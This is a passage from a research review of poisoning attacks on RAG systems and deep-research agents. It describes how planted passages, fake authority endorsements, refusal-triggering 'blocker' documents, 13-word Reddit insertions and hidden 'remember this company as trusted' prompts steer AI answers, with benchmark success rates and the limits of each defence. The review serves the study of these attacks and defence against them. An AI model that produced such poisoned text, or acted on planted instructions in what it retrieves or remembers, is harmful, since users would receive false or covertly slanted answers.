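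The fourth defence was to retrieve more passages, so that clean text would outnumber the five poisoned ones. With 50 passages instead of five, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. Zou and colleagues count this as a failure because two questions in five still got the false answer, an attacker can insert more passages, and the model has to process far more text. It was still by far the most effective of the four defences.

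None of these defences takes into account where a passage came from.

### One document instead of five

Planting five passages per question takes more work than planting one and makes the attack more likely to be discovered. AuthChain, an attack by Chang and colleagues, plants one passage per question. It succeeded on an average of 77.8% of Natural Questions items across six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. PoisonedRAG averaged 56% when Chang and colleagues limited it to a single passage.

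AuthChain's passages combine a self-contained line of evidence with a claimed endorsement from an authoritative institution. Chang and colleagues measured the effect of the endorsement on 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. When three quarters of the documents were correct, a false document led GPT-4o to the wrong answer in 2.5% of cases without an endorsement and 46.1% with one. The attacker wrote the endorsement too, but the model apparently treated it as evidence for the claim. Real provenance would have to come from a record outside the document that the attacker can't write to.

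Making better use of the evidence helps defend against AuthChain. InstructRAG has the model assess the reasons given in each passage, and AstuteRAG compares the passages with information from the model's training. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, InstructRAG cut AuthChain's success rate from 81% to 27%, and AstuteRAG cut it to 23%.

Papers on newer single-document attacks also report high success rates, but some of the tests are easy for the attacker. *ToxicRAG*, whose false documents describe a supposed change in accepted knowledge, reports success rates of 86% to 91% on Natural Questions. That test indexed 100 poisoned passages with only 115 to 127 clean ones, so nearly half of the corpus was poisoned. On MS MARCO, with 9,139 clean passages, the success rate was 61% to 63%. The datasets differ in other ways, so corpus size may not explain the whole gap, but the Natural Questions result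 is still weak evidence about retrieval from a corpus of normal size.

Models that reason at length before answering are also vulnerable. *AdversarialCoT* (2026) describes an attack that uses a single document built around a misleading chain of reasoning, with success rates up to 23% above those of earlier attacks.

### Refusals and opinions

An attacker may want the system to give no answer rather than a false one. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2025), in *Machine Against the RAG*, designed a "blocker" document that makes the system decline to answer, supposedly because it lacks information or because an answer would be unsafe. Their example is a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries. The retriever selected the blocker for the intended question more than 97% of the time and never for unrelated questions.

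A refusal is harder to recognise as an attack than a false answer, since models often decline to answer and there is no claim to check. Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on standard safety tests were more vulnerable, in part because the attack exploits how readily they refuse. Their attack requires more access than PoisonedRAG does, since the attacker must be able to query the system repeatedly and revise the document based on the replies. The attacker still has to know the question, although Shafran and colleagues argue that this is common where people use RAG to fill in standard questionnaires.

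In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) targeted whole topics rather than single questions, which is an aggregate attack in the survey terminology used earlier. They had GPT-4o write 40 questions about each of more than 80 controversial topics, then removed near-duplicates. For each topic, they altered five existing documents that argued for the desired side so that these would rank higher across the whole set of questions.

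Another model scored the stance of each answer from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour). With Qwen-2.5, answers moved by an average of 0.49 points. Answers vary from run to run even without an attack. After subtracting that variation, Gong and colleagues put the effect at 0.26 points, about an eighth of the scale. The figure for an adapted version of PoisonedRAG was 0.09. The views of people who used the poisoned system also shifted, by more than 16%.

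The effect on each answer is modest, and the attacker apparently tuned the documents on the same questions used in the experiment, so it is less clear how well the method would work on new ones. But the attack needs no false statements, so fact-checking would find little. The altered documents still argue for their original position, and the attack works by changing which side's arguments the model reads. In a private corpus, an operator who had stored hashes of the original files could detect the alterations immediately, but on Wikipedia the same alterations would be ordinary edits.

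### Text that looks ordinary

PoisonedRAG's passages can look strange to a human reader. Qian designed SilentRetrieval to avoid this. It starts with a genuine passage on the subject, changes some of the words and adds the false claim in a matching style. The resulting passages had a perplexity of 32.4, close to the 28.4 of clean text. Inserting one passage per question succeeded 57.5% of the time on Natural Questions.

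Ten annotators then rated 600 documents without knowing which were poisoned. They flagged 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's passages as suspicious, compared with 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's and 7.3% of the clean ones. With 150 documents of each kind, the difference between SilentRetrieval's passages and clean text is not statistically significant. An operator who relied on human review would miss about 85% of SilentRetrieval's passages.

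Qian's disguised attack requires access to a retriever's parameters, and its average success fell to 39.3% when the target system used a different retriever. Well-known facts such as the speed of light were also hard to attack, because the model relied on its internal knowledge instead of the passage. Fluency comparisons between attacks also call for some caution. Qian measured a perplexity of 412.6 for PoisonedRAG's text on Natural Questions, while Chang and colleagues, also using GPT-2, measured 73.8. Each team had made its own reimplementation of PoisonedRAG.

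In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) hide the false material among harmless text in the same document. They found that grouping similar passages and discarding suspicious groups can reduce the attack's success, but also makes the system substantially less useful on questions that depend on retrieval.

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the false conclusion between two passages. Neither passage states it, and each looks harmless alone, but a model that reads both will infer it. Neither would pass Zou and colleagues' test for the generation condition, so an attack can work even when no single passage meets that condition. InceptionRAG succeeded on 72.3% of Natural Questions items against a filter that looks for passages attracting an unusual amount of the model's attention, while earlier attacks reached at most 16.7%. Among models with 7 billion to 1,000 billion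 parameters, the larger ones were more vulnerable, probably because they are better at combining the two passages.

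## RAG Security Bench: the same attacks on fuller corpora

Research teams usually test an attack with their own questions, models and corpus, which makes published success rates hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks under the same conditions in a benchmark they named RAG Security Bench. They then repeated the tests on fuller corpora, which had more passages containing the correct answer.

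PoisonedRAG succeeded on 97% of Natural Questions items in its original test, without access to the retriever. In the benchmark it succeeded on 62%, which fell to 11% after Zhang and colleagues added five correct passages per question.

### How the benchmark works

Seven of the 13 attacks are meant to make the system give a false answer chosen by the attacker, three to make it refuse a particular question, and three to make it refuse every question that contains a trigger, such as the word "OpenAI". The first seven include PoisonedRAG and two versions of CorruptRAG, which is designed to make each planted passage outweigh passages that contradict it. One version fills in a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template as prose that reads like an encyclopedia entry, according to *Architecture Matters* (2026). Baolei Zhang is the first author of both the benchmark and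 the paper that introduced CorruptRAG, so the team was partly testing its own work.

The benchmark uses the three datasets from the PoisonedRAG experiment and adds SQuAD, a set of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The attacker plants five passages per question, and the system retrieves the five best matches. GPT-4o-mini writes the answers and judges them. The benchmark tests each kind of attack on 100 questions and leaves out any that the system already answers the way the attacker wants.

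Each dataset also has two expanded versions, which imitate a corpus where many documents state the same correct fact. GPT-4o-mini wrote five new passages per question supporting the correct answer for the medium version, and 30 for the large version. Zhang and colleagues put the question at the start of each new passage so that the retriever would rank the passage highly. The medium expansion added 500 texts to the 2,681,468 in the Natural Questions corpus, an increase of about 0.02%.

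### What the added passages did

Success rates fell on every dataset:

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG: original / medium / large | CorruptRAG, prose version: original / medium / large |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% / 11% / 3% | 88% / 50% / 20% |
| HotpotQA | 81% / 20% / 5% | 99% / 47% / 12% |
| MS MARCO | 81% / 30% / 8% | 96% / 66% / 44% |
| SQuAD | 91% / 21% / 4% | 96% / 65% / 33% |
| BoolQ | 65% / 35% / 11% | 91% / 48% / 18% |

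The added passages weaken the attacks partly by displacing poisoned passages from the top five retrieved. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's share of the top five fell from 96% to 48% on the medium expansion and to 19% on the large one. The template version of CorruptRAG almost disappeared from the top five on the medium expansion, and its success rate dropped from 89% to 14%.

Displacement can't explain the whole drop. In the test by Zou and colleagues, two poisoned passages out of five produced a 76% success rate. On the medium expansion, PoisonedRAG still held more than two places on average but succeeded only 11% of the time. The two tests used different models and questions, but the other retrieved passages probably matter more than those differences. For most questions in the original Natural Questions corpus, the retriever finds only one passage that supports the right answer. On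 the expansion, the remaining places mostly went to passages that stated the right answer.

The attack success rate also understates the damage. With no attack, the system answered 98% of the questions correctly on the medium expansion of Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG reduced that to 65%, although only 11% of the answers were the ones the attacker wanted. On MS MARCO, accuracy fell from 97% to 34%, and 30% of the answers were the ones the attacker wanted. An attacker who only wants to keep people from learning the right answer would therefore succeed much more often than the attack success rate indicates.

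### Why PoisonedRAG scored 62% instead of 97%

Zhang and colleagues used the original PoisonedRAG code, but its default model, PaLM 2, was no longer available. The planted passages still took 96% of the top five places, so the weakness was in their content. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the false passages, often failed to produce one that worked within the permitted number of tries. When GPT-4.1 wrote them instead, the attack's success rate against the same system rose to 84%.

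Cost was one reason for using the weaker writer. The team estimated that running the attack on Natural Questions would cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini, $96 with GPT-4.1 and $390 with GPT-4. At $96 for 100 questions, GPT-4.1 costs less than a dollar per question, which wouldn't deter an attacker who cares about only one. The team compared writers only on the original corpus, so the 11% on the medium expansion is the result for an attacker with a cheap model.

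Part of the gap remains when GPT-4 both writes the false passages and answers the questions. The attack succeeded 80% of the time in the benchmark, while Zou and colleagues had reported 97%. Scoring probably explains some of this difference, because the original scoring program slightly overstated the attack's success. The benchmark's questions may also have been harder to attack, since its system answered 82% of them correctly without an attack, compared with 70% in the original test.

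Other teams have reported different success rates for PoisonedRAG. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists an average of 92%, while Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured 74% in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A success rate for this attack means little unless the models and questions used in the test are also given.

Two of the trigger attacks did worse than their original papers had reported. On Natural Questions, BadRAG made the system refuse 35% of the time, and Phantom never did. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the benchmark's retriever, which compares embeddings by cosine similarity and so ignores the overall size of the numbers in them. With a dot product, doubling every number in a passage's embedding doubles its score, so an attacker who can tune the passage has more room to raise its ranking. When the team switched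 to dot products, BadRAG reached 81% and Phantom 97%. On the expanded corpora, both stayed at 1% or below even with dot products.

### What the defences achieved

The seven defences gave very uneven protection. These are the attack success rates on the original Natural Questions corpus:

| Defence | How it works | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, prose version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 88% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before the search | 62% | 83% |
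| InstructRAG | Has the model explain how the passages support its answer | 57% | 62% |
| AstuteRAG | Combines the passages with the model's own knowledge | 58% | 69% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately, then combines the results | 31% | 26% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes text that reads unnaturally | 60% | 89% |
| Norm filter | Removes passages with unusually large embeddings | 61% | 89% |
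| TrustRAG | Groups passages and removes suspicious ones, then also uses the model's own knowledge | 5% | 4% |

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG were much better at preventing refusals. One of the refusal attacks fell from 87% to 1% or less with either defence.

TrustRAG removes many harmless passages, so its apparent lead over the other defences is misleading. During the PoisonedRAG attack, its false-positive rate was 94% on the medium expansion of Natural Questions and 99% on the large one. Zhang and colleagues report that it often removed all five passages even when every one was harmless. This is probably because it looks for groups of similar passages, and correct passages about the same fact are also similar. On the large expansion, the system under attack answered 73% of the questions correctly with TrustRAG and 89% with no defence, so the operator would have done better without it.

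A low attack success rate can hide other failures. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without an attack, and with and without a defence. Some defences stopped certain attacks but also introduced the attacker's answer in cases where it hadn't appeared before. The ranking of the defences depended on how the researchers counted success.

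### Conversations, optional retrieval and agents

Attacks were less successful in longer conversations. Zhang and colleagues wrote five-turn dialogues that led up to the target question, and the system reworded the last turn before searching. With GPT-4o-mini, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% for a single question to 44%, and the prose version of CorruptRAG fell from 88% to 48%. The rewording made the planted passages harder to retrieve. Some models remained vulnerable to refusal attacks, one of which succeeded 80% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

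Among the more elaborate RAG systems, a design called FLARE resisted the attacks best. It has the model answer from memory first and searches only if the model assigns that answer a low probability. PoisonedRAG succeeded 11% of the time against it, and the prose version of CorruptRAG 12%. FLARE is protected because it uses the corpus less, which is a drawback when the corpus is good. Under the same PoisonedRAG attack on the large expansion, FLARE answered 77% of questions correctly, compared with 89% for the basic system. Other designs that decide when or how often to search gave little protection on the original corpus, where PoisonedRAG succeeded 55% to 70% of the time.

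RAG Security Bench also tested agents, which work through a task in several steps. These agents consulted a memory of 10,000 entries. The prose version of CorruptRAG succeeded in 51% of cases with GPT-4o and 94% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The test made the attack easier by letting the attacker set an entry's embedding to match the target question exactly. *Architecture Matters* calls the benchmark the most comprehensive evaluation to date but argues that all its configurations are variations on the standard pipeline.

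### How models from 2026 respond to false text

The leading models of 2026 resist false retrieved text better than cheaper models do, but they still often accept it. *DenialRAG* compares four cheaper models with four leading ones on three datasets. A single PoisonedRAG passage succeeded 54.7% of the time against the cheaper models and 42.8% against the leading ones. For the prose version of CorruptRAG, the figures were 76.5% and 64.7%.

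Newer models aren't always safer. The attack that gives *DenialRAG* its name succeeded 52.3% of the time against GPT-4o, 69.3% against GPT-5.2 and 39.7% against GPT-5.5. The paper suggests that claims about newer information may be especially hard to reject. A model can check an old fact against its memory, but it can't check that way whether something has changed since training, which is partly what people use RAG to find out.

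Results vary widely between companies' models too. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested 15 scenarios, in which planted text succeeded 7 times against GPT-5.3, 9 times against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 times against Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios are too few to rank GPT-5.3 against Claude Sonnet 4.6. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) measures how often web-searching agents endorse manipulated content. Averaged over six conditions, the rate was 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21.2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. Under one of the conditions, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 75%.

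A model may be able to recognise a falsehood and use it anyway. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) planted an invented concept in material that models used to rank options. When asked directly, most models called the concept fake in 62% to 95% of trials, yet it still influenced their rankings. While ranking, GPT 5.4 caught the planted material in at most 2% of trials in any setting, and Claude Opus 4.8 in at most 32%.

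By contrast, *IRB* (2026), a factuality benchmark, describes leading models as highly reliable readers that keep giving a correct answer learned in training even when the search returns the wrong text. But the wrong text in that test came from failed searches, and nobody had written it to deceive.

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used 959 multiple-choice questions to compare the effects of true but irrelevant passages with those of false ones. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. One misleading passage truthfully gives the 2016 figure, and another falsely gives that figure for 2015. The study tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions they could already answer. The true but irrelevant passage led them to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time, and the false one did so 75.4% of the time.

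Adding a passage with the correct answer cut those rates to 0.9% and 21.0%. With both passages present, the models gave the false answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the correct one did. An attacker therefore has a reason to aim for first place in a system that lists passages by rank, but the share of planted passages in the top five doesn't show whether one ranked first. The percentages are for much smaller models than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which Wang and colleagues used to help build or check the questions but didn't test.

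InceptionRAG works better on larger models. In tests on Natural Questions by Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind the benchmark), it succeeded 88% of the time with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% with the much smaller Llama-2-7B.

### Do published attacks overstate the danger?

There is a good case that the standard datasets overstate how well poisoning attacks work, because they contain so few passages with the right answer. When many documents cover a subject, five false passages have to compete with all of them, and PoisonedRAG's success rate drops to 11% or 3%. Better models lower it further. The experiments also assume that the false text is already in the corpus, and that no one else is trying to influence the same answer.

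Chen and colleagues tested this last assumption with PoisonArena, a benchmark in which attackers compete to plant different false answers to the same question. The version of PoisonedRAG that has no access to the retriever had a success rate of 74% alone but only 8% in competition, mainly because rival passages pushed its own out of the results. The success rate of another attack, GASLITE, fell less, from 87% to 58%.

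PoisonArena gives each attack a strength score, θ, based on these contests. The chance that attack A beats attack B is

P(A beats B) = e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B))

GASLITE's score is 1.69 and PoisonedRAG's is −0.23, so GASLITE should win about 87% of their contests. Competition makes a weak attacker less likely to succeed, but it does little to protect the user, who may get another attacker's false answer instead.

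The main reply to the sceptical case is that attackers choose their questions. They can target a new product, a minor official or a company rule that appears in only one document, and some topics on the live web have hardly any good sources. The expansions also give the correct passages an unusual advantage, because each passage begins with the exact question, the method PoisonedRAG uses to get its own passages retrieved. Real documents rarely do that, and an operator couldn't add such passages without knowing the questions and the right answers in advance. Even against these passages, the prose version of CorruptRAG succeeded half the time on the medium expansion of Natural Questions.

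The reply is convincing for private document stores, which often aim to keep one authoritative file per subject. For well-known public facts, the published success rates are probably too high. To learn how common each situation is, researchers would need to sample real questions from systems in use and count the independent correct passages each search returns. Zhang and colleagues did this only for their test questions. An experiment could then plant false passages among naturally written correct ones and report the attack's success rate for each number of correct passages. It would also need to report separately on questions where someone has a motive to interfere, because attackers won't choose their targets at random.

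### What other security benchmarks test

Zhang and colleagues discuss several related benchmarks, including PoisonArena; SafeRAG, which has four attack tasks; and RAGuard, which uses fact-checking questions to test how systems handle misleading documents when there is no attacker.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Tests admission or provenance? |
|---|---|---|
| RAG Security Bench | False answers and refusals under 13 attacks, with seven defences and fuller corpora | No |
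| PoisonArena | Which of several rival attackers controls the answer | No |
| SafeRAG | Whether four kinds of attack get past a RAG system's safeguards | No |
| RAGuard | Accuracy when the search returns misleading documents | No |

In RAG Security Bench and PoisonArena, the attacker can always add text to the corpus. Neither benchmark has a step at which the operator could refuse a document because of who sent it. Wang and colleagues, whose PIDP-Attack alters the user's question as well as the corpus, write that strong provenance checks on corpus updates would reduce what their attacker can do. None of these four benchmarks can measure the size of that reduction.

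## The Cornell Tech study of Reddit comments and AI research agents

In PoisonedRAG and RAG Security Bench, the attacker could write directly to the corpus. When the corpus is the live web, anyone can post a comment on a page that an AI system may later read, and the company running the system neither owns the page nor controls its content. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) tested how much effect one such comment could have. They call the attack Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP).

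The attack targets deep-research agents, programs that turn a question into several web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. An attacker can't know in advance what an agent will search for. But different searches on the same topic often return the same pages, so the attacker only has to find one of those pages and add a sentence to it.

### The same forum pages keep coming back

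The Cornell team ran 176 questions through the open-source agents STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google search results and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions covered 11 topics, such as antivirus software, brunch in Detroit and how to cancel an internet contract, with many rewordings of each question.

User-generated pages, from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 16.7% of the URLs that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. Reddit supplied more than half of these pages for every agent. The team chose topics where people rely on community advice and where manipulation could be profitable, so the shares are probably higher than for web questions in general.

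In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions. One product-comparison video came up for 11 questions. The agents found almost no such recurring pages on weight-loss supplements.

Among commercial agents, Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-generated pages, while OpenAI Deep Research took 0.4% (3 of 748). Both products may read more such pages than these figures suggest, because outsiders can see only the pages they cite. For the open-source agents, 404 Media's article *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, based on the paper's first draft, reported that nearly a quarter of all citations were to user-generated sites. The revised paper gives a share of 17% to 19%.

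### Thirteen words in a search result

Posting fake recommendations on Reddit would have misled real people, so the team left the live pages alone and altered only the copies the agent received. For each topic, they chose the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in runs without an attack. Their test software, GeoStorm, sits between the agent and the search service and adds the promotional text only when a search returns that page.

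The products were fictional, so an agent could only have found them in the added text. When asked for the best dating apps for divorced men over 50, Co-STORM normally recommended eHarmony, Match.com and Hinge. GeoStorm then added 15 words to a Reddit search result, calling an invented app, SilverPath, the top choice for such men. Co-STORM's next report presented SilverPath as the top choice and cited the Reddit thread.

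Most of the added texts were about 13 words long. Each cell below gives three percentages: how often the agent retrieved an altered page, how often it named the product after retrieving one, and how often it named the product across all runs.

| Where the text was added | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page | 60.6 / 50.6 / 30.7 | 76.2 / 48.6 / 37.1 | 57.4 / 37.8 / 21.7 |
| Three pages | 66.1 / 61.9 / 40.9 | 87.5 / 52.4 / 45.8 | 78.7 / 41.7 / 32.8 |
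| A whole forum, such as one subreddit | 66.7 / 61.0 / 40.7 | 90.3 / 56.9 / 51.4 | 86.4 / 23.1 / 20.0 |

The third percentage is the other two multiplied together. For Co-STORM and one page, 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. In the detailed results, the range of 38% to 51% is the share of reports that name the product once the agent has retrieved the page, though the paper's abstract describes it as the share that cite the attacker's text. An attacker would care more about the overall rate, which is 22% to 37% for one page.

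Spreading the message over three pages raised the naming rate after retrieval to as much as 62%. Covering a whole forum worked even better against STORM overall, but it didn't help the attacker against OmniThink, which keeps only the passages that best match each section of its report.

Even the overall rates may be a little high. STORM's figures for one page fit a total of 143 runs, not 176, with 109 retrieving the page and 53 naming the product. The missing 33 runs are probably those for the 33 supplement questions, where STORM never retrieved an altered page. Counting them would lower STORM's overall rate from 37% to 30%.

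Success also depended on the topic. Once the agents had retrieved the page, they named a fictional roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of runs, but a fictional cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. Triedman and colleagues suspect that the model is more likely to discount claims about an unfamiliar cryptocurrency, although the samples for each topic are small.

A later test used more varied questions. After the first draft appeared, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements said that people were already attempting such attacks. The team collected 460 questions from these forums, about substances with little authoritative evidence behind them, and tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM retrieved altered text for 99 questions and named the compound in 46 reports, or 10%. The attack reached far fewer questions than in the main test, but when Co-STORM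 retrieved the altered text, it named the compound 46% of the time, nearly as often as before.

WARP is an aggregate attack, in which one sentence has to work for many questions on a topic. PoisonedRAG succeeded far more often, but it needed five passages written for each question. The Cornell test gave the attacker somewhat more knowledge than is realistic, because the model that wrote the promotional text saw 80% of the questions first, but the 13-word limit left little room to tailor the text to them.

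The choice of GPT-4o-mini matters more, because newer models vary greatly in how readily they accept manipulated pages. The Cornell percentages are therefore a poor guide to any particular product on sale in December 2026. Attackers can also influence more than product recommendations. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, describe an attack in which planted documents steer an agent's follow-up questions, so that one bad source can affect the whole report.

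### What the experiment leaves out

A real comment would have to get through several steps that GeoStorm skips. Moderators would have to leave it up, and the search engine would have to index the page again after the comment appeared. The comment would also have to appear in the extract of about 25 words that the search engine shows for a Reddit page, because Reddit blocks the agents from fetching the thread and they read only the extract. GeoStorm puts the text straight into the extract.

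Triedman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how long such posts survive moderation or how search results change over time. They did test the attack without relying on the extract, by giving the agents full Reddit threads from an archive with about 130 promotional words added at the end. The agents named the product in 18% to 31% of all runs, although the planted text was at most 3.9% of what they retrieved. This result applies to agents that can access full threads.

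The chance that a comment changes a report is a product of all the steps:

P(named) = P(survives moderation) × P(indexed and shown, if it survives) × P(retrieved, if shown) × P(named, if retrieved)

If half of such comments survived and the search engine indexed and showed 40% of the survivors (both numbers are invented for illustration), the measured rates for Co-STORM and one page would give 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.061, or about 6%.

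That 6% is an average over very unequal outcomes. Four out of five comments would achieve nothing, and the fifth would get the product into 31% of reports on its topic for as long as it stayed visible. An attacker could easily post five comments. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. But a moderator who notices one may ban the account or block the product's name, which would stop the others too.

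Little evidence is available to replace the invented numbers. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT cited a new page on a marketing agency's website within 48 hours and repeated a claim that appeared nowhere else on the site. Indexing can evidently be fast, but the agency's page did not have to pass a moderator.

### Detecting the text or blocking the source

The Cornell team tried to detect the planted text by its perplexity. The planted text was slightly more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so a filter that removes garbled writing would tend to discard the genuine posts. Comparing reports written with and without the attack didn't help either, because the attack changed little of each report.

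An operator can also block user-generated sites. With eight platforms blocked, Co-STORM retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and the average quality score that another model gave its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. According to the abstract, blocking degrades the reports, but a drop of 0.04 is weak support for that. Triedman and colleagues argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and doesn't capture the loss of first-hand experience. They may well be right, but in that case nobody has measured how much blocking harms the reports.

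A less drastic option would be to weight sources differently. Tingwei Zhang, one of the three researchers, told 404 Media that language models treat a random Reddit comment and an article on a government website almost the same. Weighting by source wouldn't require an operator to recognise a fake recommendation from its wording.

### Where marketing ends and poisoning begins

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing pages so that AI systems will cite them. Marketers also call it AEO, for "answer engine" or "AI-engine" optimisation. Much of it is harmless, such as stating a product's price and limits clearly. But the technique also works for false claims, and the Cornell team used a GEO prompt to polish its advertisements for products that don't exist.

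A manufacturer that publishes an accurate specification sheet and an attacker who poisons a corpus both add documents to get the answers they want, so the definition of corpus poisoning must distinguish attackers from advertisers. Search Engine Journal proposes a scale that runs from "grounding" through "shaping" to "poisoning". Grounding gives AI systems evidence they can check, including a product's weaknesses. Shaping is visible but slanted. Poisoning is hidden, persistent and done without the user's consent.

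The article cites a report that Shopify, which sells software for online shops, publishes dozens of lists of the best e-commerce platforms and ranks itself first in all of them. According to the report, ChatGPT cites these lists when it recommends Shopify. The lists would count as shaping, since anyone who opens one can see that it is on Shopify's website. A user who reads only ChatGPT's answer may not notice that the lists come from Shopify.

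The scale works less well for the comments in the Cornell study. A fake recommendation on Reddit is visible and contains no hidden instruction, but it is clearly deceptive. A better test is whether the text misleads people about the facts or about who wrote it. By that test, an employee who poses as a satisfied customer is poisoning the corpus even if the product is good. The test is hard for outsiders to apply, because an honest customer could have written the same words.

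State influence campaigns also write for chatbots, but ordinary companies have used hidden methods too. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. The companies had put them behind links and "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one produced a summary but also added an instruction for the user's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to favour it in later answers. Every case involved a real business, including one security vendor, and free tools had made the method easy to copy.

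These prompts target the assistant's stored memory of the user, so they leave the corpus unchanged. Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many worked. It says success varied between assistants and some behaviours reported earlier no longer occur. The two kinds of manipulation could still reinforce each other. Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a website may also trust comments that strangers post there.

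### What Google, Wikipedia editors and Reddit have done

On 15 May 2026, Google changed its spam policies to name attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in Google Search as an example of spam. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results. Google's *Latest documentation updates* describes the change as a clarification. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that it came after a BBC investigation showed that misleading pages could influence Google's AI answers.

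On the same day, Google (2026) published a guide for website owners that addresses misconceptions about GEO. In one heading, as listed by Search Engine Roundtable, Google tells them they don't need to seek "inauthentic mentions". In July, Google added a guideline on fake reviews and reviews written for undisclosed rewards.

Such penalties are suited to websites whose own pages break the rules. They are less useful against one false comment in a genuine Reddit discussion, because demoting the page would also make the honest comments harder to find.

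404 Media reports that Wikipedia's volunteer editors have noticed a flood of promotional text and have taken steps to keep AI-generated material off the site. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but Triedman and colleagues point to an editor on the Chinese edition whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went unnoticed for over a decade. The Cornell study provides little evidence about Wikipedia itself, because Wikipedia and four other platforms together supplied only 6% to 9% of the user-generated pages that the agents retrieved.

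Volunteers do much of the moderation on Reddit. The r/biohackers forum banned all discussion of peptides, a group of substances sold as supplements, because companies had posted so much fake content about them. Its moderator described a thread in which someone apparently sought advice about cholesterol, waited for replies and then added a link to an app. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post. The thread was eventually taken down, but a check of new posts would have missed the advertisement because it was added after the discussion had started.

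Reddit has added controls on accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, it introduced verified profiles for brands in late 2025. These give marketers an open way to take part. In March 2026 it announced labels for permitted automated accounts and checks to confirm that suspicious accounts belong to humans, according to PPC Land. Most users don't have to pass such a check, and a paid human writer would pass it anyway.

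Reddit also said in July that its automated systems had caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that users' exposure to spam was 20% lower than a year earlier, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that it was 20% lower than in the previous three months.

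The first step of the WARP calculation requires the number of posts that got through, which can't be determined from the number caught. Carlini and colleagues could estimate the equivalent figure for Wikipedia because its edit history is public. Reddit could make a similar estimate possible by publishing how long promotional comments were visible before it removed them, along with an audit of a random sample of the comments it left up.

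## Russian influence sites in chatbot answers: why the audits disagree

The Cornell team wrote the promotional text itself, so when a fictional product appeared in a report, the team knew its source. Researchers who study real influence campaigns can't know that. Most of them run audits, in which they question chatbots on subjects a campaign has written about and score the answers. Four audits of Russian propaganda, published between March 2025 and July 2026, have headline figures of 33%, 5%, 18% and 16.6%. The figures differ mainly because the researchers asked different kinds of questions and counted different things.

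### The Pravda network and the Foundation to Battle Injustice

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that look like independent news outlets and republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. It started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation and rates news sites. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

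Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the sites publish 3.6 million articles a year, but one of the English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The researchers recall in the project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that the pages were so hard for people to use that automated collection looked like their main purpose. They named the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", the mass production of false stories to influence what language models write.

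Grooming could work by getting the articles into the data that train future models or into the web search results that a chatbot reads before answering. Only the second method is corpus poisoning. NewsGuard's report describes both, and the audits often don't distinguish between them.

The evidence about the network's purpose is indirect. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Dougan's own false stories circulate on the Pravda sites, but TigerWeb's owner is Yevgeny Shevchenko, a web developer. A contractor paid by volume might also produce millions of articles that nobody reads.

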